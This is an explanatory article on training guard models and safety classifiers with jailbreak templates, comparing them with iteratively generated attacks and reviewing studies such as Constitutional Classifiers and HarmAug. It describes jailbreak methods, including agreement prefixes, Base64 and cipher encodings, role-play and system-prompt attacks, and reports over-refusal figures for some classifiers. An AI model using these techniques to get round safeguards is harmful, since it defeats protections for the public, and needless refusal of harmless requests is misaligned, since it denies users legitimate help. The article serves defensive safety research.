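# Jailbreak templates as training data for safety models: variety, comparison with iteratively generated attacks, and generalisation

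## What is a jailbreak template, and why would anyone train on one?

A jailbreak template is a reusable text with a slot for a request, written to make a language model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. People who want to misuse chatbots write these templates and share them online. Developers collect the same templates and train models on them, because one template can turn any list of harmful requests into a list of attacks, and a model trained on those attacks may learn to refuse them. It is much less certain that the model will also refuse attacks that weren't in its training data.

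A large language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text (pretraining), then learns from examples to follow instructions. Neither stage reliably stops it from helping with fraud or weapons, so developers add safety training, which is further training (fine-tuning) on a smaller, chosen set of examples until the model refuses harmful requests. Many also run a guard model alongside it, a separate classifier that labels the user's prompt, the model's response or both as harmful or harmless. A guard model needs safety training too, because it has to learn from examples what a harmful request looks like.

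A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past these measures. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 of them from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets, all from the year after ChatGPT's release. They averaged 555 tokens (words or pieces of words), or about a page. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 answered 5% of questions about illegal activity when asked plainly, 52% on average when the questions were inside a jailbreak prompt, and all of them when the most effective prompt was used. Jailbreaks still work on some newer models. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models, and its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while jailbreaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 each.

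### A function that keeps the label

In *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) define a jailbreak as a transformation of a harmful prompt, and count it as successful when the model's response fulfils the original prompt. They compare the response with the original prompt because the transformed one may look so different that a judge could not recognise its intent.

A template is a simple case of such a transformation, in which the text stays the same whatever request fills the slot. If $x$ is the plain request, stated without disguise, and $t$ is the template, then the wrapped request is $t(x)$. *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) sorts templates into three families. Encryption templates disguise the text of the request or require an unusual format. Hijacking templates change the task or the point of view, or insert false facts. Setting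 templates give the model or the user an identity with its own principles. Each identifiable device, such as role-play or a false disclaimer, is a tactic, and one template often combines several.

For training, the useful property is that wrapping leaves the label alone:

$$\text{label}(t(x)) = \text{label}(x)$$

A request for help with a burglary is the same request when a character in a play makes it. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) describe this in terms of invariance, meaning that the model's answer should not change when the surface of the prompt changes but the harmful intent does not.

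This is an old machine learning technique called data augmentation. An engineer who wants a classifier to recognise cats at any angle rotates the cat pictures and keeps the label "cat". For text, people swap in synonyms, or translate a sentence into another language and back. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, treat jailbreak text as another augmentation. In one of their methods, they record the model's own reply, normally a refusal, to a plain harmful request, then fine-tune the model to give the same reply when that request is wrapped in jailbreak text. Nobody has to write a refusal by hand or decide again whether the wrapped version is harmful.

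Combining $M$ requests with $T$ templates gives $M \times T$ labelled prompts. For example, a developer with 500 harmful requests and 20 templates gets 10,000 training prompts, and the only human work is finding the requests and templates. One more template adds another 500 prompts. Pan and colleagues combined 100 templates with 50 harmful queries to get 5,000 prompts, which they ran on seven models for a total of 35,000 attempts. Shen and colleagues built a test set of 107,250 samples by combining 390 questions with 55 jailbreak prompts and asking each combination five times.

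The same arithmetic is the reason to doubt that this training will generalise. The developer's 10,000 prompts are combinations of 500 requests and 20 templates. If an attacker uses a new way of asking, the relevant sample size is closer to 20 than to 10,000.

A developer can still label a request correctly after wrapping it in a template, even if the wrapped prompt fails as an attack. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) found that GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand encoded requests. Shen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 wrote political campaign emails when asked plainly, but declined when a template gave it a persona with no interest in email campaigns. Rewriting requests freely with a program is riskier than using a fixed template, because the program can change what the prompt asks for. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive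 Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) had to give their attacking model an extra instruction because it would otherwise turn a request to argue for a position into a request to rebut it.

Jailbreaks have a second use in making training data. A safety-trained model will usually refuse to write harmful requests like the 500 in the running example. Developers can jailbreak the model that writes them, as Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024) did in *HarmAug*, or use a model without harmlessness training, as Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) did in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Lee and colleagues begin the model's reply with a few words of agreement, and the model completes it with a plain, undisguised request. This adds to the list of 500 requests, not to the list of 20 templates.

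### Why jailbreaks work

Wei and colleagues tested 30 jailbreak methods on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 32 harmful requests from the developers' safety tests. They offered two explanations of why jailbreaks work that researchers still use.

They called one of them competing objectives. A chatbot has learned to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can set these aims against each other. One of their attacks told the model to open its reply with an enthusiastic agreement. Following that instruction looks harmless, but a refusal is very unlikely to come after such an opening in ordinary text, so the model goes on to answer. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 22% of the requests under this attack, and to only 6% when the opening phrase was a bare greeting, so the presence of an extra instruction did not by itself explain the effect.

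The other explanation is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model gains abilities that its safety training never covered. The clearest example is Base64, a standard way of encoding data as a string of letters and digits. GPT-4 had learned the encoding in pretraining and could follow instructions written in it, but its safety examples probably contained no Base64. GPT-4 answered 34% of the harmful requests when both the request and the reply were in Base64, against 3% when the requests were in plain text. The attack failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo because that model could not read Base64 well enough, so the vulnerability depended on the ability to read the encoding. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models would not solve the problem by themselves.

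Mismatched generalisation gives developers a direct reason to train on jailbreaks. If a model fails because its safety data has gaps, the natural fix is to add the missing kinds of prompt, such as encoded requests and role-play, each with a refusal as the target. Each known template shows a kind of instruction that the model can follow but may not have learned to refuse. The case for this training is less direct when the failure comes from competing objectives. Wei and colleagues trace that failure to the training objective itself, which penalises the model for straying far from its pretrained behaviour even while it learns to be safe, and they suggest that a full solution may have to start in pretraining. Training on requests wrapped in jailbreak templates could perhaps still lead the model to refuse in the cases that the data covers.

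They doubted that fixing weaknesses one at a time would work. Public documents suggested that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play, and the results were consistent with this. Of four popular role-play templates from a sharing site, three never worked on Claude and the fourth worked on 9% of the requests, while the best of the four worked on 75% against GPT-4. But an attack that combined several other tactics, including Base64, succeeded on 84% of the requests against Claude. Claude also refused a harmless question about a mythical creature when it was placed inside two of the role-play templates. The evidence is indirect, since outsiders could not see Claude's training data, but it raises two concerns about training on templates. The model may not learn to resist other kinds of attack, and it may refuse harmless requests because they resemble known attacks.

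### How an attack is made, and when

Attacks can also be generated iteratively, by a program that writes a prompt, observes how a target model responds, and revises the prompt until it works. Two such programs, GCG and PAIR, appear often in this literature. GCG uses the target's gradients (a calculation of how each small change to the prompt would alter the output) to find a string of tokens, usually gibberish, to add to the request. PAIR has a second language model write the prompt, read the target's reply and try again, so its attacks read like ordinary prose. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) similarly divides attacks into gradient-optimised, template-based and LLM-written. Usage varies, however. Xu and colleagues reserve "template-based" for methods that mutate finished templates to find a version that works, which is already a kind of search.

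When the attack was made is a different matter from how, and people often run the two together. A static attack set is one that a developer collects before training and never updates, wherever it came from. All four combinations are possible:

| | Made before training, then frozen | Made against the current model |
|---|---|---|
| **From templates** | Wrap the 500 requests in 20 known templates | Try templates on the model as it stands, alter them, keep the ones that work |
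| **By search** | Reuse attacks that a program found earlier, often against another model | Run the search again as the model changes |

Han and colleagues trained on 100 harmful requests paired with attacks from public PAIR collections. A search had produced those attacks, but it finished long before training began, so the set was as static as a list of templates. In *HarmBench*, a widely used collection of harmful requests and tests, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) instead kept improving a pool of 180 GCG attacks during training. At each step they drew eight attacks, ran five rounds of GCG on them against the current model, and trained the model to refuse the results. An experiment that compares fixed templates with a live search like this one changes both how the attacks are made and whether they are updated during training, so if the search did better, the experiment would not show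 which difference mattered.

Timing matters just as much in testing, because an adaptive attacker, who searches for prompts that beat the defended model itself, can produce very different results from a fixed list of attacks. Bayoumi and colleagues measured the difference for defences that only rewrite the prompt and check the response, with no training. On the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, their best defence let through 9.7% of a fixed set of attacks and 45.0% when the attacker had ten tries. Much of the rise came from repeated tries alone, since an attacker that never saw the model's replies still succeeded on 41 of 100 sampled targets. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes adaptive attacks that fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences.

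### Keeping score

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate (ASR). Mazeika and colleagues write it as

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(f(x_i), y)$$

where $x_1$ to $x_N$ are the attack prompts, $f(x_i)$ is the model's response to one of them, $y$ is the harmful behaviour that the attacker wants, and $c$ is a judge that returns 1 if the response exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it does not.

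Two published rates may have different denominators. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 wrapped requests get harmful answers. Counted by prompt, the ASR is 10%. But if each of the 500 requests got through in exactly two of the 20 templates, an attacker who tries all the templates gets a harmful answer to every request, and the ASR counted by request is 100%. Judging criteria also differ. Wei and colleagues did not score answers for quality or accuracy, whereas Shen and colleagues required an actual answer to the question and rejected general descriptions of the topic.

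Guard models need other measures, the true-positive rate (the share of harmful inputs the guard flags) and the false-positive rate (the share of harmless inputs it flags by mistake). An early version of the defence by Bayoumi and colleagues used a classifier to choose which prompts to protect. The classifier labelled 116 of 300 harmful HarmBench requests as safe, so its true-positive rate was 61%. Those 116 requests accounted for 73% of all successful attacks.

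Over-refusal is the corresponding fault in a whole system, where harmless requests are refused or blocked. A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero but is useless, so an ASR is of little use without an over-refusal rate. When Bayoumi and colleagues applied their final defence to Llama-3.1-8B, refusals of harmless but alarming-looking prompts rose from 8.0% to 25.6%.

A safeguard against templates may learn to recognise the template and ignore the request inside it. Shen and colleagues retested their main jailbreak prompts on the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and found that the average attack success rate had fallen from 67% in June to 10%, while the model's response to plain requests had hardly changed. The model now refused to answer "what is the result of 1 + 1" when the question was placed inside one of the old prompts. Random typos in a tenth of the words raised the best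 prompt's success rate from 48% to 86%. OpenAI had not said what it changed, but these results are what one would expect from such a safeguard.

The developer with 10,000 prompts could easily end up with the same thing. All of them are harmful, so the template text alone predicts the label perfectly, and a guard model can do well in training by memorising the 20 templates. The obvious remedy is to put harmless requests into the same templates and label the results harmless. Researchers call a harmless request in the style of a jailbreak an adversarial benign prompt. Putting 500 harmless requests into the 20 templates would produce 10,000 of them with as little effort as before.

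## How does a production safety classifier use templates in its training data?

In January 2025 Anthropic published an unusually detailed account of how it trains its guard models, called Constitutional Classifiers. An input classifier labels the user's prompt, and an output classifier labels the response as the chatbot writes it, so the system can stop a harmful answer partway through. Jailbreak techniques are only one part of the training data, and not clearly the most important part.

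Sharma and colleagues turned to guard models after trying safety training on the chatbot itself. In preliminary experiments, they fine-tuned a model on successful attacks, but the improvement did not reliably carry over to other settings, for instance from ordinary text to code.

They built two systems, whose results are easily confused. The prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Human attackers tested it for two months, but it refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, far too much for a product. The later system covered only chemical weapons and used a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, for its classifiers. It produced the automated test results and added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on Claude.ai.

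### From written rules to wrapped requests

The pipeline begins with a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary English about which topics to block and which to allow. For the chemical-weapons system, the blocked topics include acquiring, producing and weaponising the most dangerous chemicals. The allowed topics include school chemistry, cooking and gardening advice. Hacking, fraud and assassination are also allowed, because the classifiers are meant to detect only chemical-weapons content.

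Next, a language model without harmlessness training writes requests covering these topics, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model filters out any refusals. The developer now has a long list of plain requests, like the 500 in the running example, with labels that follow from the constitution. To change the policy, the developer edits the rules and generates the data again.

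Templates are used in the augmentation step, along with other methods. Sharma and colleagues translate the text, paraphrase it, change the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), apply jailbreak techniques, and combine these operations, which they call transformations. Combining them quickly multiplies the data. The largest number of transformations in any experiment they report is 66, from which developers can form 4,290 ordered pairs, though pairing adds no new transformations.

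Anthropic withheld some details of the pipeline for security reasons, including the list of 66 transformations. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many are fixed templates with a slot rather than freer kinds of rewriting. Anthropic's announcement of the work mentions rewriting prompts "in the style of known jailbreaks", which could mean either.

The prototype's training set also included augmented harmless examples, which can stop a classifier from merely memorising templates. How well this works depends on whether each augmentation technique appears about equally often in harmful and harmless examples, which Sharma and colleagues do not report.

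They made one deliberate exception to the rule that wrapping leaves the label alone. The input classifier learns to block any prompt that tries to teach the chatbot a cipher or a private code, whatever the prompt is asking for. If $t$ is a template of this kind, then

$$\text{label}(t(x)) = \text{harmful} \quad \text{for every } x$$

The exception exists to protect the output classifier, which reads the response without the prompt and may be unable to interpret a coded reply. For these prompts, the correct behaviour is to recognise the template and ignore the request. As a result, the system also blocks harmless puzzles written in a made-up code.

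The last two sources of training data are automated red teaming, in which a program writes new jailbreaks, and a fixed pool of harmless prompts and responses. Anthropic collected this pool from outside contractors, not from its users.

Each trained classifier produces a score, and the system blocks anything that scores above a threshold. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreak attempts within fixed limits on false positives. For example, the classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the share of multi-turn conversations flagged in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

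### Which parts of the data help

Sharma and colleagues varied the number of transformations, which corresponds to the number of templates (20) in the running example. They trained input classifiers with 1, 4, 12, 30 and 66 transformations, and output classifiers with 0, 1, 3 and 11. Every run used a quarter of the full training data, so the classifiers with more transformations had more variety but apparently not more text. They measured the true-positive rate within the false-positive limits, both on all the jailbreak attempts and on only those whose techniques were absent from training.

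More transformations generally made both classifiers better at catching attacks. Sharma and colleagues plotted the gain but gave no number for it in the text, so its size is hard to state precisely. Translations and jailbreak techniques also each count as one transformation, so the experiment supports variety in general but doesn't show that templates add more useful variety than paraphrases do.

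Larger training sets and larger classifiers also brought substantial improvements. On the input side, larger classifiers had a smaller gap between familiar and unfamiliar techniques, so part of the way to close that gap may be a more capable classifier instead of a longer list of templates.

The largest gain they quantified came from harmless data. They retrained the classifiers without any of the synthetic examples generated from the allowed topics, but kept the contractors' harmless prompts. The classifiers trained with those synthetic examples were over 40% more robust than the ones trained without them.

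Harmless training examples can help a classifier catch attacks, even if it learns nothing new about attacks, because they let the developer lower the threshold for blocking. Suppose a classifier gives a harmless chemistry question a score of 0.7 and a disguised question about weapons a score of 0.6. To avoid blocking the chemistry question, the developer has to set the threshold above 0.7, which lets the attack through. If training on more harmless examples brings the chemistry question's score down to 0.2, the developer can set the threshold at 0.5 and catch the attack.

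Sharma and colleagues then split the allowed topics into harmless chemistry, harmless topics outside chemistry, and harmful topics outside chemistry. Leaving out any of these made the classifiers worse, especially the output classifier. Harmless requests inside jailbreak templates ought to help for the same reason, but the researchers did not test those separately.

Harmless questions in technical chemistry remained hard to distinguish from harmful ones. The finished classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder set written for specialists. In real conversations about chemistry, they blocked another 3.4% of queries that the chatbot had not refused.

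### The mixed record of automated red teaming

Automated red teaming is the part of this pipeline most similar to an iteratively generated attack. A language model without harmlessness training receives descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and a forbidden request from the synthetic data. It outlines a whole conversation, then fills in the outline. The program tries the result on a target system and adds successful attacks to a pool, which supplies examples for later attempts. Because the process starts from a list of known techniques, it is partly a way of producing new variations on old templates.

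Sharma and colleagues found that this data improved the prototype, but only after filtering. Many attacks produced harmful responses that did not answer the original question, and training on those made the classifiers worse. Training on every attack that counted as a success led to over-refusal. They therefore compared each response with an unrestricted model's response to the plain request, and kept the attack only if the two overlapped enough. To balance the labels, they added a nearly equal number of harmless questions on dangerous subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. Even with these questions, the red-teaming data generally made up less than 2% of the training set.

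Sharma and colleagues left all the automated red-teaming data out of the chemical-weapons system. Preliminary experiments had shown that its harmless questions were too close to the constitution's harmful categories, which made the labels noisy. Because the problem was in the harmless half of the data, leaving it out is no evidence that generated attacks teach a classifier less than templates do. The prototype's improvement is weak evidence in the other direction, since they published no figures for it. A year later, Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* still listed automated red teaming as a possible source of better training data.

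### The test on unfamiliar techniques

To test the chemical-weapons system, Sharma and colleagues wrote jailbreak attempts for ten questions about chemical weapons. They combined techniques from published research, from their own internal attacks on prototypes, and from text transformations such as ciphers and translation. They discarded prompts that failed to get a harmful answer from an unrestricted model, which removed attempts that had lost the meaning of the original question. They set aside 5,681 attempts that used techniques absent from the training augmentation. Some were entirely new, and some were designed specifically to get past guard models.

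The classifiers cut the attack success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%, and no single transformation got answers to all ten questions. They also did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet acting as a guard model with written instructions, even when it was given 32 examples. Since the classifiers are built on Haiku, a smaller model, much of their advantage comes from the training data.

The sources disagree about which attempts these figures describe. Sharma and colleagues report them for the held-out jailbreaks in the paper, but Anthropic's announcement gives them for 10,000 synthetic prompts, without saying that any were held out. According to an appendix to the paper, the system blocked 96.7% of a set of 10,000. If that is the full set of attempts, at most 330 can have succeeded, whereas a success rate of 4.4% would require 440. On the held-out set, 4.4% is about 250 attempts, which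 is within that limit. The paper's version is therefore more likely to be right, provided that both calculations used the same thresholds.

This is encouraging evidence about unseen attacks, though the test is narrower than "held-out" suggests. Although the techniques were new, the training data covered the subject in great depth. Sharma and colleagues also used their jailbreak attempts to choose the thresholds, so the test data was not fully held out. This probably inflated the result only slightly, because there were so few settings to adjust.

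The output classifier did better on the held-out attempts than on the full set, and Sharma and colleagues suggest two reasons. An unfamiliar prompt can still produce a familiar kind of harmful response, so the responses may not have been new to the output classifier. The unfamiliar techniques also tended to make the chatbot's answers worse, which may have made them look more suspicious. Some of the 95% therefore comes from a classifier that never reads the template, so the figure is good evidence for the whole system but weaker evidence that training on known templates teaches an input classifier to recognise new ones.

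The input classifier helped a great deal against human attackers. On a sample of prompts from people who attacked the prototype, a model with no safety training gave harmful answers 16% of the time, and ordinary safety training lowered this only to 14%. Adding the input classifier lowered it to 2%, and using both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. The 16% figure is low because many attackers had changed the meaning of the questions.

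### What human attackers did

Anthropic had invited 405 people to attack the prototype, and 183 took an active part. They received ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly every question in a subject. Sharma and colleagues' central estimate is that the participants spent about 4,700 hours on the task. Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unrestricted model gives.

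None of the successful attacks used the well-known universal jailbreaks. The most successful attackers mostly reworded the questions to look harmless, or elicited very long answers that scored well with the automatic grader. This would be expected if the prototype had made known templates ineffective and attackers had switched to other methods. But the prototype also refused 44% of ordinary traffic, so it would have stopped many attacks for reasons unrelated to its training on templates.

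The defence did less well in a public trial in February 2025. Anthropic released a version aimed at chemical weapons and challenged people to get past it on eight questions. The 339 people who succeeded on at least one question spent roughly 3,700 hours on the trial. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four people then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Successful strategies included codes and role-play, often through the system prompt. Training had already covered coded communication and changes to the system prompt, so including a type of attack in the data did not protect against every new attack of that type.

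### When more data cannot help

The next version of the system changed what the classifier reads. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two kinds of attack that evaded the earlier design. Some scattered pieces of a harmful request for the chatbot to put together, and others had the chatbot disguise its answer.

No training set can prevent all the errors that disguised answers cause in an output classifier that reads only the response. A response about flavourings may be harmless in one conversation and a coded answer about dangerous chemicals in another. If the wording is the same in both, the classifier must give both the same label, so it will be wrong about one of them.

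Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the response together with the prompt. They did not design new training for it. Their ordinary input classifiers, trained on synthetic data from the established pipeline, already worked well when also given the response.

They paid people to attack this design and two later versions of it, and counted high-risk vulnerabilities. They classed an attack as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unrestricted model gives.

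| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The comparison between the top two rows is only suggestive. At the older system's rate, 226,000 attempts would have turned up about four vulnerabilities, so finding two could easily be luck. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems combined, which had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the older rate. However, the exchange classifier was a larger model than the output classifier it replaced and cost 50% more to run. The questions and rewards also changed between rounds. The systems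 protected different versions of Claude, though Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much.

The attacks they had found also made the model's answers less accurate. Claude Opus 4 answered 74% of the questions on a difficult science test correctly when asked normally, but only 32% under one attack and 49% under another. The difference between the two attacks worried them because it suggests that attackers could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

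The production system keeps the exchange classifier but uses it sparingly. A probe, a very small classifier that reads the chatbot's internal activations, checks every conversation and passes on about 5.5% for closer inspection. During a month of running alongside real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break it and found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak.

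These results come from a bounty programme, and stronger attackers exist. Experts working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two exchange classifiers, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. These experts are much closer than the bounty participants to the adaptive attackers who matter most for a deployed system.

Cunningham and colleagues also tested classifiers on about 7,000 conversations from earlier human attacks, using only people whose conversations had never served as training data. This separates the data by attacker and not by technique, so the same technique could still appear in both the training and test data. On this set, attacks succeeded about 1.4% of the time against their best probe. They had trained the probe on about a quarter of the available data, and adding more did not improve it.

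### How other developers divide the data

In its published research, by contrast, Google DeepMind used existing jailbreaks and automated red teaming only to test its probes, not to train them. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained the probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training data contained short and multi-turn attacks, ordinary harmless prompts, and harmless prompts that are easily mistaken for attacks.

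This gives a cleaner measure of how a classifier handles jailbreaks absent from its training data, but the classifier can't learn from them. Kramár and colleagues concluded that probes need both a suitable design and varied training data to generalise broadly. They also reported that jailbreaks remained partly unsolved and that their methods did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Google has used the findings in the probes that guard Gemini, though the training data for the deployed probes may differ from the research data.

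More recent work keeps the templates in training and chooses the harmless examples more carefully. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a production guard model trained on roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples for each new technique. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, went further and built a research dataset of matched pairs. They rewrote each harmful request into a harmless version that kept as many of the same words as possible, then put both inside the same wrapper. They used 261 wrappers, of which 257 were public jailbreak templates and four were encodings. Each wrapper therefore appears equally often with each label, so memorising it doesn't help a model predict the label.

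Wu and Wei trained probes on up to a million such examples to see how far more data would take them. They measured error as the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen harmless example above a harmful one, so that guessing gives 0.5. For one of their probe designs, the error followed approximately

$$E(N,D) = E(N) + \bigl(0.5 - E(N)\bigr)\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}}$$

where $N$ is the size of the model whose activations the probe reads, $D$ is the number of labelled examples, and $B$ is a constant fitted to the task. More examples shrink the last term towards zero, but leave $E(N)$, the error that remains with unlimited data. That floor fell as the model grew. The same form held for jailbreaks and for the five other tasks they tried, with different constants for each. Wu and Wei varied the number of examples and not the number of wrappers, so the formula describes the benefit of more examples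 from a fixed collection of templates, not the benefit of adding new ones.

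## What is gained by jailbreaking the model that writes the training data?

Wu and Wei had 261 jailbreak templates, but a developer also needs harmful requests to put in them. Public datasets contain a limited range of these requests, and the obvious way to get more is to ask a language model to write them. When Lee and colleagues asked Gemma-1.1-2b-it, a small safety-trained model from Google, it wrote a request only 13% of the time and otherwise refused.

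HarmAug jailbreaks a language model so that it will write harmful requests, then uses them to help train a guard model. The guard has 435 million parameters, about a twentieth of the size of the guard it learned from, so that it might run on a phone. The extra requests helped, but less than the headline results suggest, and models that need no jailbreak can write them about as well.

### From a jailbroken model to labelled data

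The program shows Gemma a few harmful requests from an existing dataset and asks for a new one. Starting Gemma's reply with a few words of agreement raised the success rate from 13% to 97%. Instructing Gemma to open with agreement instead, as in the attack by Wei and colleagues, gave a success rate of 10%. Lee and colleagues suggest that safety training seldom covers replies that have already begun with agreement. They count any reply without a recognisable refusal as a success, so some of the 97% may not have been harmful requests.

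Gemma wrote 100,000 requests this way. For each one, a safety-trained Llama 3 model wrote a refusal, and a Llama 2 model stripped of its safety training by fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples wrote a harmful answer. A third copy of each request had no response, so that the guard being trained would also learn to judge requests on their own. Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter guard model from Meta, then labelled all 300,000 examples, counting those that scored above 0.5 as harmful.

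The labelling step matters because the generator sometimes writes harmless requests when asked for harmful ones. One was for a story about the ethics of AI impersonation, which Llama Guard 3 gave a harmfulness score of 0.002. Other flaws are harder to filter out. Of the 16 requests that Lee and colleagues print as examples, six end with a comment on why the request is harmful or offensive, which no real attacker would add. A guard could learn to rely on these comments, much as it could memorise a template. About half of the 16 express contempt for some group of people, two concern hacking and none concerns weapons. The sample is tiny, but this range may reflect the wording of the prompt, which asked for "offensive content".

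### The distillation loss

Training a small model to imitate a large one is called distillation. The large model is the teacher and the small one is the student. Here the student was DeBERTa-v3-large, a model that reads a whole text at once and outputs a label, and does not generate text. Lee and colleagues trained it on their synthetic data together with the training part of WildGuardMix, a public dataset that Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) describe in *WildGuard*. The student minimises

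$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[(1-\lambda)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(\cdot\mid x_i,r_i)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x_i,r_i)\bigr)+\lambda\,\ell_i\Bigr]$$

$$\ell_i=-c_i\log q(1\mid x_i,r_i)-(1-c_i)\log q(0\mid x_i,r_i)$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $x_i$ is a request and $r_i$ is the response to it, which may be empty. The label $c_i$ is 1 if the example is harmful and 0 otherwise. The teacher's probabilities for the two labels are $p$, and the student's are $q$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and is zero when they agree. The other term, $\ell_i$, penalises the student for giving the recorded label a low probability. The paper prints $\ell_i$ without the minus signs, which must be an error, since that would reward the student for mistakes. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms,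 and Lee and colleagues used 0.5.

They got the best results from hard labels, which round the teacher's probabilities to 0 or 1. The divergence then reduces to $-\log q(k\mid x_i,r_i)$, where $k$ is the teacher's verdict. For the synthetic examples, the recorded label is also the teacher's verdict, so the two terms are identical and $\lambda$ makes no difference. On these examples the student learns to repeat the teacher's verdicts, including any mistakes.

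### How much the extra requests helped

Lee and colleagues tested the guards on four public datasets. Two of them, OpenAI Moderation and ToxicChat, contain prompts only. In HarmBench and the test part of WildGuardMix, the guard also sees a response. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged items that really are harmful) and recall (another name for the true-positive rate) at one threshold:

$$F1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

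AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises the same trade-off over all thresholds. The table gives averages over the four datasets, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Guard model | Parameters | F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (the teacher) | 8 billion | 70.8 | 77.2 |
| Aegis-Guard | 7 billion | 70.4 | 78.9 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 74.8 | not available |
| Student, no added data | 435 million | 72.7 | 79.6 |
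| Student with random word edits | 435 million | 71.3 | 81.6 |
| Student with prompts from a trained attack generator | 435 million | 72.8 | 80.5 |
| Student with HarmAug | 435 million | 73.6 | 83.6 |

The 435-million-parameter student guard beat guards of 7 billion parameters and more on AUPRC even without HarmAug's added data, so much of the headline result is due to WildGuardMix and the choice of student model. Adding the HarmAug data raised AUPRC by 4.0 points and F1 by 0.8 points. The AUPRC gain is well outside the variation between the three training runs, but the F1 gain is about the size of that variation.

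HarmAug also did better than the two other ways of adding data, random word edits and an attack generator. The word edits swapped in synonyms and inserted, moved or deleted words, so they produced new wordings of old requests. The attack generator was a small language model trained to write natural-sounding prompts that the teacher would score as harmful. It supplied 100,000 prompts, as many as HarmAug, so the number of new prompts doesn't explain HarmAug's advantage over it.

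Nearly all of the gain came on the two prompt-only datasets. AUPRC rose from 78.7 to 87.9 on OpenAI Moderation and from 68.4 to 75.5 on ToxicChat, but hardly changed on HarmBench and fell slightly on WildGuardMix. Without the copies that had no response, average AUPRC was 76.3, worse than with no added data. HarmAug therefore seems to have helped mainly by training the student model more on classifying prompts without responses.

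The computational savings are much clearer. The student needed 0.6% of the teacher's arithmetic per token, a quarter of the time and 12% of the memory. Running it on the WildGuardMix test set cost about 2 cents, compared with 8 cents for Llama Guard 3. These savings come from the student's size and would be the same whatever data it was trained on.

### More requests, same disguises

Lee and colleagues measured variety by grouping similar prompts with a clustering program. It found 65 clusters in the original dataset and 332 after they added the synthetic requests. This suggests that Gemma introduced new subjects or phrasings, but the comparison had no control of equal size. The program forms a cluster wherever enough similar prompts lie close together, so a much larger dataset can produce more clusters even if its new prompts are fairly ordinary. The benefit of adding data shrank as the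 synthetic set grew from 20,000 to 100,000 requests. Lee and colleagues suspect that Gemma repeated itself, because it wrote each request without seeing the earlier ones.

However their variety should be measured, these examples add new requests but no new disguises. In the running example, HarmAug would extend the developer's list from 500 requests to 100,500 but leave the 20 templates unchanged. Wrapping every request in each template would then give about two million prompts that share the same 20 disguises.

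Lee and colleagues tested their student on CipherChat, a set of harmful requests and responses encoded as ASCII character codes. Its AUPRC was below 50, despite the 100,000 extra plain requests in its training data. After they fine-tuned it on just 25 encoded pairs, mixed with ordinary examples, its AUPRC on CipherChat rose above 90. A few encoded examples therefore improved detection on this test more than many plain requests had, but the result shows only that the student learned that particular encoding.

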